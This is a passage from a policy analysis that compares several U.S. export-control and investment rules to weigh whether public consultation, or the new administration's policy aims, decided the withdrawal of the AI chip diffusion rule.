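Treasury's outbound investment rule is the best example for anyone who thinks consultation helps. Treasury asked for comments twice, used the first set to write its proposal, and published the final rule after the election. The rule took effect 18 days before the presidency changed parties, and the new administration kept it. In December 2025, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which put parts of the program into law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound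 Investment to China* explains.

In the act, Congress approved Treasury's work but also called for several substantive changes. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that Treasury must make these changes in new regulations by March 2027.

But the outbound investment rule had political support that the diffusion rule lacked. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) attributes the legislation to several years of debate in Congress and a bipartisan consensus that such limits belonged in a statute. Members of both parties already wanted to restrict investment in China, which could explain why the rule lasted. That support may also have made Treasury more willing to consult, since officials had little reason to fear that consultation would defeat the policy. The sequence of events is also consistent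 with the comments having strengthened the bipartisan consensus, by letting Treasury deal with investors' practical objections before Congress took up the bill.

#### The connected vehicles rule

The connected vehicles rule shows that BIS could take two rounds of comments on a national security rule and still finish it the same week the diffusion rule came out. BIS also estimated the connected vehicles rule's costs at $160 million to $250 million a year. According to GAO's report, BIS issued it under emergency-powers laws, not ECRA, so the exemption for export controls did not apply.

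Following proper procedure also left the rule more exposed to the change of president. Because it was a major rule due to take effect on March 17, 2025, 60 days after publication, the postponement paragraph in Trump's freeze covered it. A postponement would have mattered little, because it would have ended on March 21, four days after the date BIS had chosen. A rule that had gone through consultation and was due to take effect later in the spring would have been easier to stop.

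The rule's procedure alone cannot show how the rule has fared since. The procedure is good evidence that consultation was feasible, but weaker evidence that consultation protects a rule.

#### The foundry due diligence rule

The foundry rule is the hardest case to explain for those who blame the diffusion rule's failure on procedure. BIS issued it in the same week, under the same statute and without first proposing it, and gave companies much less time to comply. It requires factories that make advanced chips for other companies to presume that the chips are meant for data centers, and therefore often need a license, unless the factories can show otherwise. One way to do so is to work with a chip designer that BIS has approved.

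The Trump administration has kept the rule in operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for designers from April 13 to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process the applications. Officials expected to approve about 20 more designers as a result. In November, BIS tightened the rule by reducing the ways chips from designers in certain countries could escape the presumption.

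BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the new procedures as a response to "requests from the public", so companies had apparently asked for at least some of them, though they had not seen a draft. The rule amended controls that BIS had already revised several times, and it was mainly about keeping chips away from China. It started to bind companies only 11 days after the inauguration, whereas new officials had 115 days to decide about the diffusion rule. Any of these differences might help explain why this rule lasted and the diffusion rule did not.

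#### The affiliates rule

The affiliates rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they own at least half of. The Trump administration issued it without notice, but eight months into its term, so nobody could object that it was issued by an outgoing administration. BIS suspended it after 41 days.

China's government seems to have had more influence on the suspension of the affiliates rule than anyone who sent comments. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the latest extension, to January 10, 2027, with the truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended some of its own export controls for another two months from November 10, to carry out what the two governments agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. The two suspensions run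 for almost exactly the same period. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had not considered the public comments on the rule when it extended the suspension, and would consider them in later rulemakings.

If BIS had consulted on the affiliates rule first, it might have written a better one. It would probably still have suspended the rule, because Washington could offer the suspension in the talks.

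#### What five rules can show

The foundry rule shows that a late export control issued without notice is not bound to fail. The affiliates rule shows that an administration may set aside its own rule within weeks for reasons unrelated to comments. Neither case shows how much consultation improves a rule's chances. It might still help a great deal on average, with these two as exceptions.

The larger difficulty is that the rules differed in much more than procedure. Both rules that went through consultation targeted foreign adversaries, while the diffusion rule also limited sales to allies. A useful comparison would require a worldwide control that burdened friendly countries and American exporters, went through notice and comment, and then passed to a president of the other party, but none of these rules meets all those conditions.

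A rule's target does not perfectly predict its fate either. The affiliates rule fell mostly on Chinese companies, and the administration suspended it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security also relaxed its licensing policy for some advanced chips going to China. In all five cases, the rule's fate depended at least partly on whether it suited the trade and technology policy of the time.

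### The reasons officials gave

According to Kharon, Commerce gave three reasons for dropping the diffusion rule in May 2025: the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements, held back American innovation, and damaged relations with the countries that BIS had put in Tier 2. None of these reasons concerned the lack of notice or the late timing.

Consultation could have addressed the objections about burden, innovation and diplomacy to different degrees. BIS could have reduced the burden by simplifying the paperwork, raising the limit on small orders and settling the question of replacement chips. The innovation objection was a prediction that limits on sales would weaken American companies. Comments could have provided better evidence about this, but the Biden administration had already heard the prediction from industry in December and gone ahead. To satisfy Poland or Portugal,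 BIS would have had to change the list.

Official reasons may not be the real ones, so the administration's later actions are also relevant. In July 2025, Trump ordered Commerce to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications. Commerce then published a Federal Register notice with 28 questions about how to run the program and received 238 comments. That was more than three times as many as the diffusion rule's docket listed in May 2025, although many companies presumably commented because they hoped for federal support. The administration was clearly willing to consult about selling more AI technology abroad, but the diffusion rule was meant to limit those sales.

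One of the 28 questions was whether to create a "trusted partner" program for foreign countries or companies, which sounds a little like Tier 1. In the November 2026 rule, BIS went further and warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. The administration had objected to "downgrading" dozens of countries, but it was prepared to downgrade some itself. It objected to a fixed ranking that put friendly governments in the second tier before they had done anything wrong, and perhaps also to giving up a useful threat, but it does not seem to have opposed ranking countries in principle.

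The Trump administration also has not treated the lack of prior comment as a serious defect in its own rules. Between September 2025 and November 2026, BIS issued at least six rules on export controls without proposing them first: the affiliates rule, its suspension, the extension of that suspension, the change in licensing for China, the new deadline for chip designers, and the rule that replaced the diffusion rule. Officials who thought the lack of prior comment alone justified withdrawing a rule would have had trouble defending these six.

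According to news reports cited in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), Biden's officials said they had consulted Trump's team, a stronger claim than having briefed it. If they had, the consultation did not win the agreement that mattered most.

Outside lawyers have also mostly attributed the withdrawal to the rule's effects. Morrison Foerster wrote in November 2026 that the withdrawal came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies over the rule's impact. Judgments about process tend to concern future rules, like Aaron Woolf's advice in June 2025 about BIS's next chip controls.

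### The case that consultation mattered

The best argument for consultation is that the new administration's policy was unsettled. The administration left the rule in place for almost four months, told Polish officials that it was reviewing feedback, and announced its decision only two days before exporters had to comply. Lawyers described a heated debate inside the government. If the decision was close, a better rule might have changed it.

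After the withdrawal, few people could say what would replace the rule. Jenner & Block thought the administration might adopt a stricter worldwide licensing system with no tiers, remove the exception for small orders, concentrate on smuggling centers such as Southeast Asia, or negotiate with governments one at a time. Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, also found it unclear whether new rules would add license requirements to those that existed before January 2025. Worldwide licensing evidently remained a serious possibility in spring 2025.

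Some members of Congress also supported a rule of this kind. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had wanted a global approach, and several of the rule's Republican critics asked for a replacement rather than repeal alone. If the diffusion rule had been shorter, with a single arrangement for the EU and the support of a few large companies already secured, it might have looked like a usable stopgap while Commerce worked on a replacement. Commerce could have suspended the country caps and kept the rest, much as it kept and adjusted the foundry rule.

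For wider consultation to have saved the rule, BIS would have had to publish a proposal by September 2024 at the latest. It would also have had to make changes it had so far refused to make, because commenters who are heard and then overruled are not usually won over. The rule that consultation helped to save would have been a license requirement with looser limits or no tiers.

### The case that policy decided it

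The opposing argument is that a longer comment period would not have resolved the rule's conflict with the new administration's aims. The administration wanted American companies to sell AI technology widely, and it wanted to bargain with each government over access. A published system of caps and tiers hindered both. In 2025, lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis reported speculation that dropping the rule would make deals with individual governments possible.

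BIS's decision in November 2026 supports this reading. By then the agency had had the comments for 18 months and could have revised the worldwide license requirement. Instead, it repealed the requirement and added license requirements for only five countries, which is close to the targeted approach on Jenner & Block's list. The foundry rule's survival also supports it, since that rule had the same procedural faults as the diffusion rule but fit the administration's policy.

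The policy may have hardened only because the rule caused so much anger, and a calmer start might have left officials more open to worldwide licensing. That could be true of the diplomacy, where the surprise made matters worse. It is less convincing for the companies, which had attacked the caps in December 2024, before BIS had released anything, and would have had the same commercial interests after a year of hearings.

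The second argument is much stronger for the tiers and caps than for worldwide licensing. Some Republicans wanted broad controls, and the administration had no replacement ready, so a well-prepared rule without country caps might have had a reasonable chance of surviving. That chance was probably less than even, since the administration did little to keep any worldwide requirement when it wrote its own rule.

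The election probably mattered more than consultation or drafting. If Biden's party had kept the White House, BIS would most likely have read the comments, corrected the text and issued a second version, as it did a year after the chip controls of October 2022. The rule's procedural faults were the same whoever won, but they endangered it because the officials who were supposed to fix its mistakes afterwards belonged to an administration that did not want the policy.
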